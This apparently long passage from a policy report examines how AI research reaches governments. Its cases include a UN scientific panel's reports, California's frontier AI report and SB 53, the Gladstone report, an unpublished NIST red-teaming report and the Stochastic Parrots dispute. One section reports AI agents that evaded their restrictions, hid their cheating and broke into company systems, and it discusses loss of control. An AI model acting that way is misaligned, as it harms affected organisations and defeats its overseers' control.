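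Some claims lost more detail in news coverage. The summary mentions a study finding that the length of "certain software tasks" AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Le Poidevin's wire story reports that AI's "task complexity" is doubling at that rate, without mentioning software or that the finding comes from a single study.

UN officials were less cautious than the panel. At the launch, Secretary-General António Guterres said "the science is here", and Ressa repeated his line that "We can no longer say we did not know", according to a United Nations transcript. In a United Nations press release, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, called the report's findings on inequality "independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The panel had labelled the report "preliminary" on its cover and had summarised other people's research without verifying it again.

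The Geneva meeting was for discussion, so it is unclear what harm would have come from delaying the report until September to check its numbers. But a new panel that missed its first meeting might have struggled to get anyone to read its second report.

Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the first detailed criticism on 8 July, the day after the dialogue closed. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) argues that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate was to document them. It also points out that the panel criticises companies for testing their own products, then relies heavily on figures from those companies. That reliance is partly defensible because, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had warned, an assessment limited to peer-reviewed research excludes the most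 current information, which the companies hold. The panel could still have marked which figures came from developers.

Another critic, Salvaggio (2026), argues in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that each major definition of AI since 2019 has moved the people who build it further into the background. In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development wrote of systems that pursue "human-defined objectives", whereas the UN panel writes of machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio expects this wording to shape policy for years. The panel's next annual report, due for a second dialogue in New York in May 2027, will be the first chance to check that prediction. But the panel was adapting older definitions, so even if governments copy its wording, its early report will have been one step in a shift that began elsewhere.

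### The brief on loss of control

The panel can issue thematic briefs between annual reports. The first covered an incident between May and July 2026 involving AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got around their restrictions, tried to hide that they had cheated, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had directed the individual steps. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR and wider research.

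The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had named three conditions that could lead to it: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that permit it. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's brief, Bengio said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people could stop more capable agents, which may be better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do.

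According to the UN's page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations. It described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, as options for governments to consider. According to the press release, the panel does not treat its uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

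The same press release, however, drops this care in one sentence: "In simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling." The press based its headlines on that sentence. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) stayed close to the original. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is 'unravelling'* (2026) applied the word to AI safety as a whole. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a story from the UN's own news service reprinted by Global Issues, said that "current firewalls" were unravelling and that the panel was calling for action, though the brief made no recommendations. The reporters had some excuse, since the press release also quotes a panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying that "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The release prints most of that quotation twice in a row,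 which suggests that it was prepared in a hurry.

The panel released the brief as an advance unedited version so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week. Nine days later, the UN's page still had no final text to compare it with, and critics were quoting the unedited version in October. The UN says on the page that it will post updates at the same address and list earlier versions below them, which is better practice than most think tanks follow. But the label implies only that the brief will be edited, not that the panel will send it to outside specialists. Readers can't tell from the word "unedited" whether the science is in doubt or whether only minor corrections will follow.

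### What governments did with the brief

Two days after the release, Bengio addressed the Security Council. He called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also spoke and asked for international cooperation. Xinhua's account does not mention the brief.

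Bengio's language was much stronger than the panel's. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, he told members that they faced "an unprecedented threat" and that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a person had committed them. In Pielke's terms, the panel acted as an honest broker on Monday by laying out options, and its co-chair was an issue advocate by Wednesday. Scientists are entitled to do both, but a diplomat who heard the speech and skimmed the brief could easily have thought that the panel had made Bengio's recommendations.

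The meeting changed few minds among the major powers. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance. AI did have the diplomats' attention that week. It "was everywhere", according to the subtitle of *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. But the brief probably accounts for only a small part of that attention, because the incident had been public for weeks, company executives attended the meeting, and a paper on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, came out the same month.

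There is better evidence of use in countries that do not lead AI development. On 3 October the National Human Rights Commission - Lebanon published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), a long article on the incident that starts from the panel's warning and connects it with human rights. Lebanon has no leading AI company and few specialists who could have investigated the incident. A UN panel is most useful to officials in such countries because they have fewer other sources, but they are also the least able to notice a mistake in an unedited text.

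### An accident or a badly behaved company

On 6 October three of the Umeå critics returned to the subject in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026), which argues that the panel presented a company's negligence as a mystery about machines. In their view, the agents did what one would expect of software with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. If the problem is misaligned agents, the obvious remedy is more alignment research, whereas a careless company can be made to pay damages under existing law. The panel discussed liability but stressed the difficulties, such as proving what caused the harm and deciding what counts as reasonable care.

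They also object to language that attributes motives to the agents. The panel explained that words like "cheat" and "try" were shorthand for observable behaviour, but it also wrote that agents had "willingly" risked getting no reward for the good of the group.

The panel partly answers its critics in its own text. Its explanation of the shorthand attributes the behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", and its press release calls poor cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". But the critics are right about the emphasis, since the press release says that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without saying in that sentence who overlooked them. They are less convincing when they treat corporate negligence and the agent's behaviour as competing explanations. A company can be negligent in how it contains an agent that really does work around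 its instructions, and a court could hold the company liable without settling what goes on inside the model.

This dispute shows that an early brief can reach governments first without settling how the facts are interpreted. The panel's first brief carried the UN's name, but a rival account of the same facts was published within about two weeks. By then, most of the world's governments had already heard the panel's account in New York and gone home.

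### Funding and conflicts of interest

In July, Tucker and colleagues had raised a separate question about funding. The preliminary report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and it includes no declarations of the members' own interests. The critics said this was not evidence of capture. They asked for individual declarations, a permanent conflict-of-interest committee with recusal rules, and pooled funding so that no donor could be linked to a particular report. One of them, Virginia Dignum, disclosed that she had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

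The matter became news on 25 September, two days after the Security Council meeting. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the kind of companies the panel assesses. According to the headline, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest.

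An acknowledged conflict of interest is a reason to check a text more carefully, but it does not show that anyone distorted it. It seems unlikely that the panel wanted to please OpenAI's backers, since its brief was about OpenAI's agents breaking into another company. A subtler worry is that donors who care about catastrophic risk, and who also invest in AI companies, may favour experts who see the danger in the technology more than in how companies behave. That would match the Umeå group's complaint about framing, though many researchers without such donors share those experts' view.

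Outside roles matter as well as money. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design. He also urged the Security Council to promote this kind of AI. He has been open about the role, and he may have founded the organisation because he believes in the approach. But a delegate should be able to learn this from the report, without looking up 40 biographies.

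### Credibility with scientists and legitimacy with governments

*The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, appeared three weeks before the preliminary report. It argues that the panel has to strike a balance, because scientists need freedom from governments to be credible, while governments need some involvement before they will treat the findings as legitimate. Oweke had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, which wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel. Richer countries strongly opposed this.

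The richer countries mostly won, but the governments then could not agree on detailed rules, so the panel's leaders must write their own procedures for reviewing drafts, choosing evidence and handling conflicts. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main job at a large US technology company. The panel's most widely reported text so far is a thematic brief, and Oweke notes that these briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

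Others had proposed ways to publish quickly without skipping the checks. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that working groups release preliminary drafts as soon as they approved them, and final versions after consulting a separate expert committee. This resembles what the panel now does, except that Oxford's plan specifies who would do the second check. Carnegie Endowment analysts had preferred to split the work, with the UN producing slower reports in close cooperation with governments and other groups publishing faster ones. Under that division, the International AI Safety Report would have covered breaking news, and the UN panel would not have covered the Hugging Face incident.

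### The climate panel's drafts

The IPCC, which Bommasani took as his model, works very differently. Its authors write a first draft for outside experts, a second for experts and governments, and a final draft for governments before they approve the summary line by line. Reviewers sent more than 78,000 comments on the first volume of its latest assessment, published in 2021. Afterwards, the IPCC publishes the drafts, comments and authors' replies, so anyone can trace how a sentence changed. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its responses to expert feedback too.

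Drafts leak because so many reviewers see them. In December 2012 Alec Rawls, a blogger who had registered as an expert reviewer, posted a draft of the next climate science report and claimed that one sentence was an admission that the sun played a large role in global warming. Scientists replied that he had misread it, and the final report, published nine months later, concluded that human influence was extremely likely to have been the main cause of warming since the mid-twentieth century. In 2021 activist scientists leaked part of a draft on cutting emissions because they expected governments to water down the summary before the public saw it.

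Both leaks mattered because outsiders could compare what the authors had drafted with what governments later approved. The UN's AI panel has less to leak because it publishes unedited text itself and no government can rewrite its conclusions. But readers who suspect that a donor, an employer or a co-chair's own campaign has influenced the wording have no earlier draft to compare it with.

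## Government reports opened to comment, shown first to the press or withheld

California published the draft and final versions of an expert report on AI, and its legislature published successive versions of the law that followed. Outsiders can therefore trace some of the report's sentences into the law and see where legislators cut them.

### California's draft and final reports

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, submit to audits and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. He agreed that the state should not wait for a disaster, but wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to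 lead a report on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. That December the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) announced that it would publish a draft, take written comments and issue a final report by the following summer.

The draft came out on 18 March 2025. Twenty-four named specialists, including Bengio and the sceptic Arvind Narayanan, reviewed it by invitation. Anyone else had three weeks to comment. In its announcement, *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader*, the California Governor's Office (2025) described the draft as a working paper and linked to a comment form.

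The first news stories about the draft were calm. SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025) led with the advice that lawmakers anticipate risks nobody has yet observed. LAist's *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models*, a story by the nonprofit newsroom CalMatters, put the proposed remedies in its headline. The draft warned of "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms", but that line appeared well down the story.

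People who usually disagree about regulation all liked something in the draft. A lobbyist for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the working group's careful survey of existing law. Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on transparency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who was about to publish *AI 2027*, told CalMatters that the draft seemed like progress, though he wanted more specific proposals. The main complaint in LAist's story came from Jonathan Mehta Stein, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who thought the draft mostly recommended that the state wait and see.

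This agreement was easy because the draft took no position on any bill. By September, Anthropic supported SB 53, the bill based on the report, while the same trade group opposed it unless legislators amended it.

The working group received more than 60 comments. Universities, companies and nonprofits each sent at least a quarter of them. Some commenters published their submissions. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) wrote about liability and insurance in *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) cited an index on which AI developers met an average of 37 out of 100 transparency indicators in October 2023 and 58 in May 2024. The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, summarises the objections without naming who made them, so readers can't tell which came from companies that the rules would affect.

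| Subject | What commenters said about the draft | What the final version did |
|---|---|---|
| State of the technology | Its account of AI capabilities and risks was already behind events | Added several paragraphs of new evidence |
| Transparency | Disclosure should serve a clear purpose; whistleblower protection needed more detail | Said disclosure works best when people can act on it; raised protection for whistleblowers who are not employees; acknowledged that companies might challenge disclosure rules on free-speech grounds |
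| Incident reporting | Key terms had no precise definition, and reporting would be a burden | Gave more weight to starting with a narrow definition, and mentioned reporting fatigue |
| Which models to cover | Commenters disagreed about thresholds based on computing power, though all saw flaws in them | Criticised reliance on computing power alone more strongly |
| Concrete legislation | Stein wanted recommendations that legislators could act on directly | Still took no position on any bill |

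The working group said it still disagreed with many of the critiques, and it withdrew none of its main conclusions. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance*, published at the time, listed eight principles in the draft, and the final report's eight cover the same subjects. The comments made the report more precise and led the group to give more attention to legal obstacles. A good round of journal review might have made roughly the same improvements, but much more slowly.

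The most important change reflected new evidence and had little to do with mistakes in the draft. The working group wrote in June that evidence on two dangers, AI helping novices with weapons and people losing control of AI, had grown since March. In April OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safeguards. As with the International AI Safety Report, anyone who kept using the March draft would have underestimated the risk.

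### From the report to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, ten weeks before the draft report came out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was then only a statement of intent and said the eventual law might include the working group's findings. When the draft appeared, Wiener said his office was deciding which recommendations to use.

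The clearest evidence of influence is in the law's opening findings, which explain why the legislature acted but do not bind anyone. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), credits the working group by name and repeats five of its eight principles almost word for word. One of the five originally listed "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as the key instruments of transparency, but the law's version omits third-party evaluations.

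The missing phrase matches what happened to the rest of the bill. In July, *SB 53* (2025), a hearing analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, said that the bill "seeks to implement the recommendations of the Working Group Report". The committee proposed adding yearly outside audits from 2030, expressly to carry out the report's recommendation on third-party assessment. Eight weeks later, the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) listed the audits first among the provisions that legislators had removed or narrowed "to address opposition concerns".

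| What the working group favoured | The bill in July, with the committee's amendments | The law Newsom signed on 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Developers publish a safety protocol, and a report on each new model | Largely kept, but with the full duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
| Outside assessment of risk | Yearly audits from 2030 | No audits; large developers describe how they use outside assessors |
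| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks |
| Reports of dangerous incidents | To the Attorney General, usually within 15 days | To the state's emergency office on the same timetable, with some categories limited to cases of actual harm |
| Thresholds that can change with the technology | The Attorney General may redefine which developers the law covers | The Department of Technology makes recommendations, and the legislature decides |

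After the public comments, the working group added the issue of protecting whistleblowers who are not employees to its final report. The July version of the bill covered contractors, but the September version dropped them. Comments could improve the report, but companies had a second, more effective chance to object once there was a bill to amend.

The law also differs from the report on which developers to cover. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and imposes most of its duties only on developers above the revenue threshold. The working group had warned against using computing power alone, and against using company size as a general test, because a small company can build a dangerous model. But it also said that a revenue threshold could make sense if the aim was to protect start-ups, so both sides of the debate could quote the report accurately.

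The law kept some of the working group's technical vocabulary. The group had advised asking whether outsiders could check if a threshold applied to a given company, which it called "external verifiability." The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists that term among the criteria the department must weigh when it recommends changes to the definitions. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General make those changes directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

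Legislators copied the report's wording, named it as the source and recorded the reasons for some of their changes, which is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between the report and the later law. But most of the ideas were older than the report. SB 1047 had included safety protocols, audits and whistleblower protections in 2024. The working group's larger contribution was probably political. Newsom had asked for evidence, and experts he had chosen supplied a basis for a narrower bill that he could sign. The California Governor's Office (2025) cited their report when it announced the signing, and Wiener thanked Newsom for convening them.

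The early draft's effect is harder to judge. The final report came out on 17 June, and the committee analysed a version of the bill dated 8 July. Even if legislators had seen no draft before June, they would have had most of the summer to use the final report. The draft gave Wiener's staff and the lobbyists three more months to prepare and may have made the final report less surprising, but there is no sign that it added anything to the law that the final report alone would not have.

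In July Wiener wrote that the final report had emphasised "the growing evidence for risk of severe harm", and quoted its list of AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. He omitted that the working group, in the same passage, had called the evidence for these risks "unclear but growing". The law is more careful and says only that "there is concern" about them. The July analysis also repeated Bengio's description of the evidence dilemma at length, and cited *AI 2027*, a speculative story, in a footnote about when human-level AI might arrive. The story had reached a legislature's staff within about three months of publication.

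### Gladstone AI and the word "extinction"

Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs US officials on AI, wrote a 247-page report for the State Department under a $250,000 contract and delivered it on 26 February 2024. The public first heard of the report on 11 March through a TIME exclusive, *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, published the day the report came out.

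Coverage led with the phrase "extinction-level". The report claimed that AI could, in the worst case, pose an "extinction-level threat to the human species". TIME kept the qualification in its opening sentence but not in its headline. CNN's headline that week also used "extinction-level" and mentioned the State Department. Extinction was already part of the debate. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement about the risk of it the year before.

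The report's title, *An Action Plan to Increase the Safety and Security of Advanced AI*, describes its contents better than the headlines did. Gladstone recommended that Congress:

- create a federal AI agency and make it illegal to train models above a limit on computing power, which the agency might set just above the level used for GPT-4
- require developers to get permission to train and release models above a lower limit
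- urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders
- tighten controls on making and exporting AI chips, and pay for more safety research

The report's first page said that its recommendations did not reflect the views of the State Department or the government. An official later confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report, and repeated that it did not represent the government's views. The department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation had wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The department did not answer TIME's questions, including one about what the bureau had decided.

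Calling the report "government-commissioned" was accurate but made it look more official than it was. The company also had an interest in one recommendation, because it sold briefings to officials and urged the government to spend more on educating them. Mark Beall, one of the three authors, had left to start a political fundraising group for AI safety, which launched on the day the report came out. TIME disclosed both facts, but well below the headline.

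The expert criticism in the first story focused on the proposed remedies and barely touched on the methods. Greg Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the proposed ban on large training runs "extremely unlikely to be adopted". He also doubted that a US law against publishing weights would achieve much, because developers could move abroad. Allen was responding to a summary from TIME, so he could not have assessed how Gladstone reached its conclusions. Even so, the story included more outside comment than Axios's exclusive on the sequel to *AI 2027*.

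The methods did deserve scrutiny. Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 officials, experts and AI company employees. Many of the most worrying accounts came from unnamed employees. Identifying them might have put their jobs at risk, but readers could not question them. According to CNN, Gladstone had also asked technical staff at leading laboratories how likely it was that an AI incident would have global and irreversible effects during 2024. Their answers ranged from 4% to 20%, though Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased.

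No such incident happened in 2024. That does not refute the estimates, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times out of five. The estimates would still have been of little use to an official, because nobody knows how many people Gladstone asked, how it chose them or what each of them counted as irreversible.

Allen's forecast has held up. Congress did not adopt the report's main proposal, a ban on training above a fixed limit, and companies went on to train much larger models than GPT-4. The exclusive brought the report attention but may also have made its other proposals easier to dismiss. Better chip controls and more safety research were fairly ordinary ideas, but the public first heard about them alongside warnings of human extinction and talk of prison sentences.

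### The test results that NIST did not publish

In October 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, helped run an exercise at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. Teams of researchers spent two days attacking several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a program that generates video avatars. They found 139 new ways to make the systems do things they shouldn't, such as producing misinformation or leaking personal data.

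The exercise also tested NIST's own guide to the risks of generative AI, which companies can use to examine their products. Participants found some of its risk categories too vaguely defined to use in practice. NIST finished a report on the exercise near the end of the Biden administration and did not publish it. Will Knight of WIRED described the report in August 2025, and the magazine released the text.

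NIST gave no public reason. Neither the agency nor the Commerce Department, which oversees it, answered WIRED's request for comment. The explanations, which differ, all come from people who took part in the exercise or knew about the decision, most of them anonymous. Some said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. One participant connected the decision to a move away from topics associated with diversity and inclusion. Others suspected that officials had become more interested in chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, or wanted better relations with technology companies.

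The dates partly support the first explanation. Donald Trump had promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and did so on his first day in office. In July 2025 his administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation and diversity from its main AI risk framework. But one former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing anything had already become very difficult under Biden. If so, officials may have withheld the report because they expected to be told to. Anonymous participants who wanted their work published are also likely to suspect politics, though the cause could have been an overworked office or doubts about the text.

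The delay hurt some parts of the report more than others. By August 2025 the tricks that worked on Llama were ten months old, and Meta had released newer models. The criticism of NIST's guide was still useful, because companies could go on using the same vague categories. One participant, Alice Qian Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University, told WIRED that others could have learned from the report where the guide works and where it does not.

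Officials remained interested in such exercises after the report was withheld. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses, much as the teams in Arlington had done. The plan came out before WIRED's story, so the story can't have prompted it. The organisers of any new exercise would have had good reason to want the lessons of the Arlington one, which were still unpublished.

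The White House was more secretive in 2026, when it declined to publish the framework it uses to evaluate frontier models before release. Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, requested the records and then sued for them. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government promptly handed over 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The legible parts show that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, took part in the discussions, but reveal almost nothing about what the government tests or what a model must do to pass. Some secrecy may be justified, since a company that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, but it is much harder to justify withholding the legal basis and the general criteria. Protect Democracy's lawyer argued that hiding them invites corruption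 and avoidable mistakes, and said that the group would continue the case.

### The Stochastic Parrots dispute

NIST's report stayed out of public view for most of a year and drew little attention, whereas a 2020 paper became famous within days of Google trying to keep its name off it.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, is about the risks of ever larger language models. It is mainly a review of existing research, with well over a hundred references. The authors made four main points. Training large models takes a lot of energy and money. Text collected in bulk from the internet over-represents some groups and contains their prejudices, and there is too much of it for anyone to check properly. The race to build larger models draws researchers away from other approaches. Fluent output leads people to think a model understands language when,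 in the authors' view, it only stitches together likely sequences of words. The authors called such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance.

Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comment, and she and her co-authors had submitted it to a conference. In November 2020 Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and set conditions for staying. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

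Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the draft ignored too much relevant work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said the authors had given internal reviewers only a day's notice when the rules required two weeks. Colleagues replied that Google often cleared papers at similarly short notice. Google's review was closer to clearance than to peer review, because the managers who judged the text worked for a company that was selling the technology.

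The dispute caused nearly all the early attention. The first headlines were about a Black researcher losing her job at Google, and more than 2,600 of the company's employees eventually signed a letter supporting her. Most of the signers could not have read the draft, which was still under review at the conference. The public learned its contents mainly from MIT Technology Review, whose reporter had obtained a copy from Bender. A literature review by the same researchers would ordinarily have reached a few thousand specialists the following March.

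The dispute also brought the paper's argument to the attention of some policymakers. On 17 December nine members of Congress, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, wrote to Google's chief executive to ask about Gebru's departure and what the company was doing to reduce the risks of large language models. They relied on a journalist's summary of the draft in MIT Technology Review, before any conference had published the paper. Wyden and Clarke had proposed a law on biased algorithms in 2019, which suggests that the dispute gave them another example of a problem that already concerned them.

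The paper passed peer review and appeared at the conference in March 2021, with a note that some authors' employer had required them to remove their names. The argument became more important after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when people who had never followed the quarrel at Google needed a short way to express doubt about chatbots and "stochastic parrot" was available. Sam Altman joked about the phrase on Twitter that December, and the American Dialect Society later voted it the AI-related word of the year for 2023. By then the dispute was three years old and the phrase no longer depended on it for attention, though far fewer people might have known the phrase without the dispute.

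The dispute largely explains the attention in 2020, while the argument, especially its two-word summary, better explains how people framed the subject after 2022. Neither clearly changed a law, but the dispute led Google to promise changes to how it reviews sensitive research and handles such departures.

One of Google's complaints turned out to have some merit. The paper repeated an estimate that one elaborate way of designing and training a language model had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In April 2021 David Patterson, Dean and other researchers, most of them at Google, reported that the real figure was about 88 times lower, or a little over three tonnes. The original estimate was based on less efficient hardware and a misunderstanding of how Google ran the search for a good design. The conference's reviewers could hardly have caught the error, because the data that disproved the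 estimate belonged to Google. The company would have lost much less if it had published the correction in December and let the paper appear.

### Why these cases are hard to compare

Other differences between the cases explain their outcomes just as well as the way each report was released. At least one case is consistent with openness producing laws, at least one with exclusives producing headlines, and at least one with suppression backfiring.

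California's report had an official sponsor who needed it, a pending bill that could use its findings, and recommendations moderate enough for companies to accept in part. It would have had these advantages even if the working group had not released a draft. Gladstone's client had promised nothing, and Gladstone recommended measures that no US government was likely to adopt. Three weeks of public comment would not have made a ban on large training runs popular in Congress, but commenters might have persuaded Gladstone to explain its survey or drop it.

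Control of the first headline probably affected what people remembered. The California and Gladstone reports both warned of severe harm, but only Gladstone became known for it. However, Gladstone's wording was much stronger, so if twenty newspapers had received it under embargo, they might well all have run headlines about extinction. A fair test would compare two similar reports released in different ways, or use one report whose first news story differed from place to place.

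Attempts to suppress a document may backfire mainly when someone prominent is willing to object. Gebru was a well-known researcher who could describe her treatment in public, and newspapers write about Google every day. The participants in NIST's exercise mostly spoke anonymously, few people had heard of the exercise, and their report had little visible effect even after WIRED released it.

The public learns of a withheld report only if somebody leaks it, sues for it or resigns over it. Comparing withheld reports with published ones therefore leaves out those that governments successfully suppressed, which makes suppression look less effective than it is. WIRED's sources said that NIST had held back several other AI documents besides the one on the Arlington exercise, and nobody outside the government can judge what difference they would have made.

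## How much unreviewed research reaches regulators and legislators

To measure how often unreviewed research reaches officials, several teams have counted citations in comments to regulators, scholarly papers on AI policy and official documents. Their counts cover research on AI in general, or on every subject, so reports on catastrophic risk probably make up only a small part of the totals.

### Preprints in comments to US agencies

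When a US agency plans a rule or wants information, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone may send written comments. In November 2026 Tran and colleagues published a count of the sources cited in comments on AI dockets. They chose 40 dockets, from 10 federal agencies, that had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These drew 13,698 comments. The team excluded comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with copies of mass letters and a few other files, which left 2,664. The dockets covered much more than safety. One of the mass letters, for example, came from artists who objected to AI companies training on their work.

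The comments cited about 26,500 sources. More than half were websites, and about a fifth were research articles. Of the 4,451 citations to research articles that the team sorted by publication status, 1,867 (41.9%) were to preprints.

A paper's status can change, so the team recorded it as of the day the comment arrived. If researchers posted a paper in January and a journal published it in December, a comment from June that cites the paper counts as citing a preprint. Without this rule, the count would have missed many cases in which a regulator received a finding before reviewers had approved it. The team checked the coding of 180 papers by hand and found 11 mistakes. Even if every mistake had shifted the count in the same direction, correcting them would change the share of preprints by only about six percentage points.

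The share of unreviewed research in the comments is probably higher than 41.9%. RAND's biology study, Anthropic's risk reports and *AI 2027* are neither journal articles nor preprints. The method would most likely count a link to one of them as a website, along with news stories and company blogs. Nobody has worked out how much research is in that category.

Preprints made up 26.4% of the research citations from trade groups and 51.0% of those from civil society groups. But a single institute can raise its whole sector's figure by sending several long comments full of preprints. After adjusting for comment length and for repeated comments from the same organisation, Tran and colleagues found no significant difference between any two types of commenter. Their estimates are imprecise, and a civil society group's odds of citing a preprint rather than a reviewed article could be anywhere from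 about a fifth lower than a business's to nearly twice as high.

Commenters cited 921 different preprints, and 401 of these (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That is well below the estimate of about 77% for computer science preprints in earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues, but many of the 921 were recent and may still be under review. The team did not compare the preprints with the published versions, so it is unclear how many of the 401 had different conclusions when published.

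### Commenters who cite their own research

Businesses cited their own research much less often than universities did, but when they did so they mostly cited preprints.

| Commenter | Research articles cited | Written by the commenter's own organisation | Of those, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 748 | 117 | 75 (64.1%) |
| Civil society groups | 1,302 | 179 | 87 (48.6%) |
| Universities | 1,146 | 462 | 178 (38.5%) |
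| Government bodies | 173 | 27 | 5 (18.5%) |
| Trade groups | 443 | 7 | 2 (28.6%) |

A regulator has some reason to be wary of a company's unreviewed paper about its own technology. But the company may be the only organisation able to run the test, and it needs journal publications less than a university researcher does. The 75 citations are only about 4% of all preprint citations in the comments, and they may come from a handful of large companies. Tran and colleagues present the pattern as something to investigate further.

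Businesses also cited fewer sources than other organisations, though more than individuals. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they suspect may be a delaying tactic. A more innocent explanation for some of the gap is that a company describing how its own product works has little need to cite sources. The team also treats civil society groups as honest brokers, in Pielke's sense, because these groups cite many kinds of source. This inference is weak because the team did not record which policies each comment supported.

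The study can't show that any of these citations affected a regulator. The team did not examine what each citation was for, and many of the dockets have not led to a regulation, so there is often no final text to compare with the comments. Even when a final text exists, an agency may cite a comment and change nothing. Tran and colleagues cite a separate survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, which found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. This makes it plausible that officials pay attention to research in comments, but it doesn't show whether they check if a paper has passed review.

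Federal agencies may now have more reason to check whether the research they use has been peer reviewed. President Trump's May 2025 executive order on "gold standard science" tells them to rely on research that is reproducible and transparent, and lists unbiased peer review among its criteria. An agency that based an AI rule mainly on preprints would give the rule's opponents an easy objection.

### Scholarly papers about AI policy

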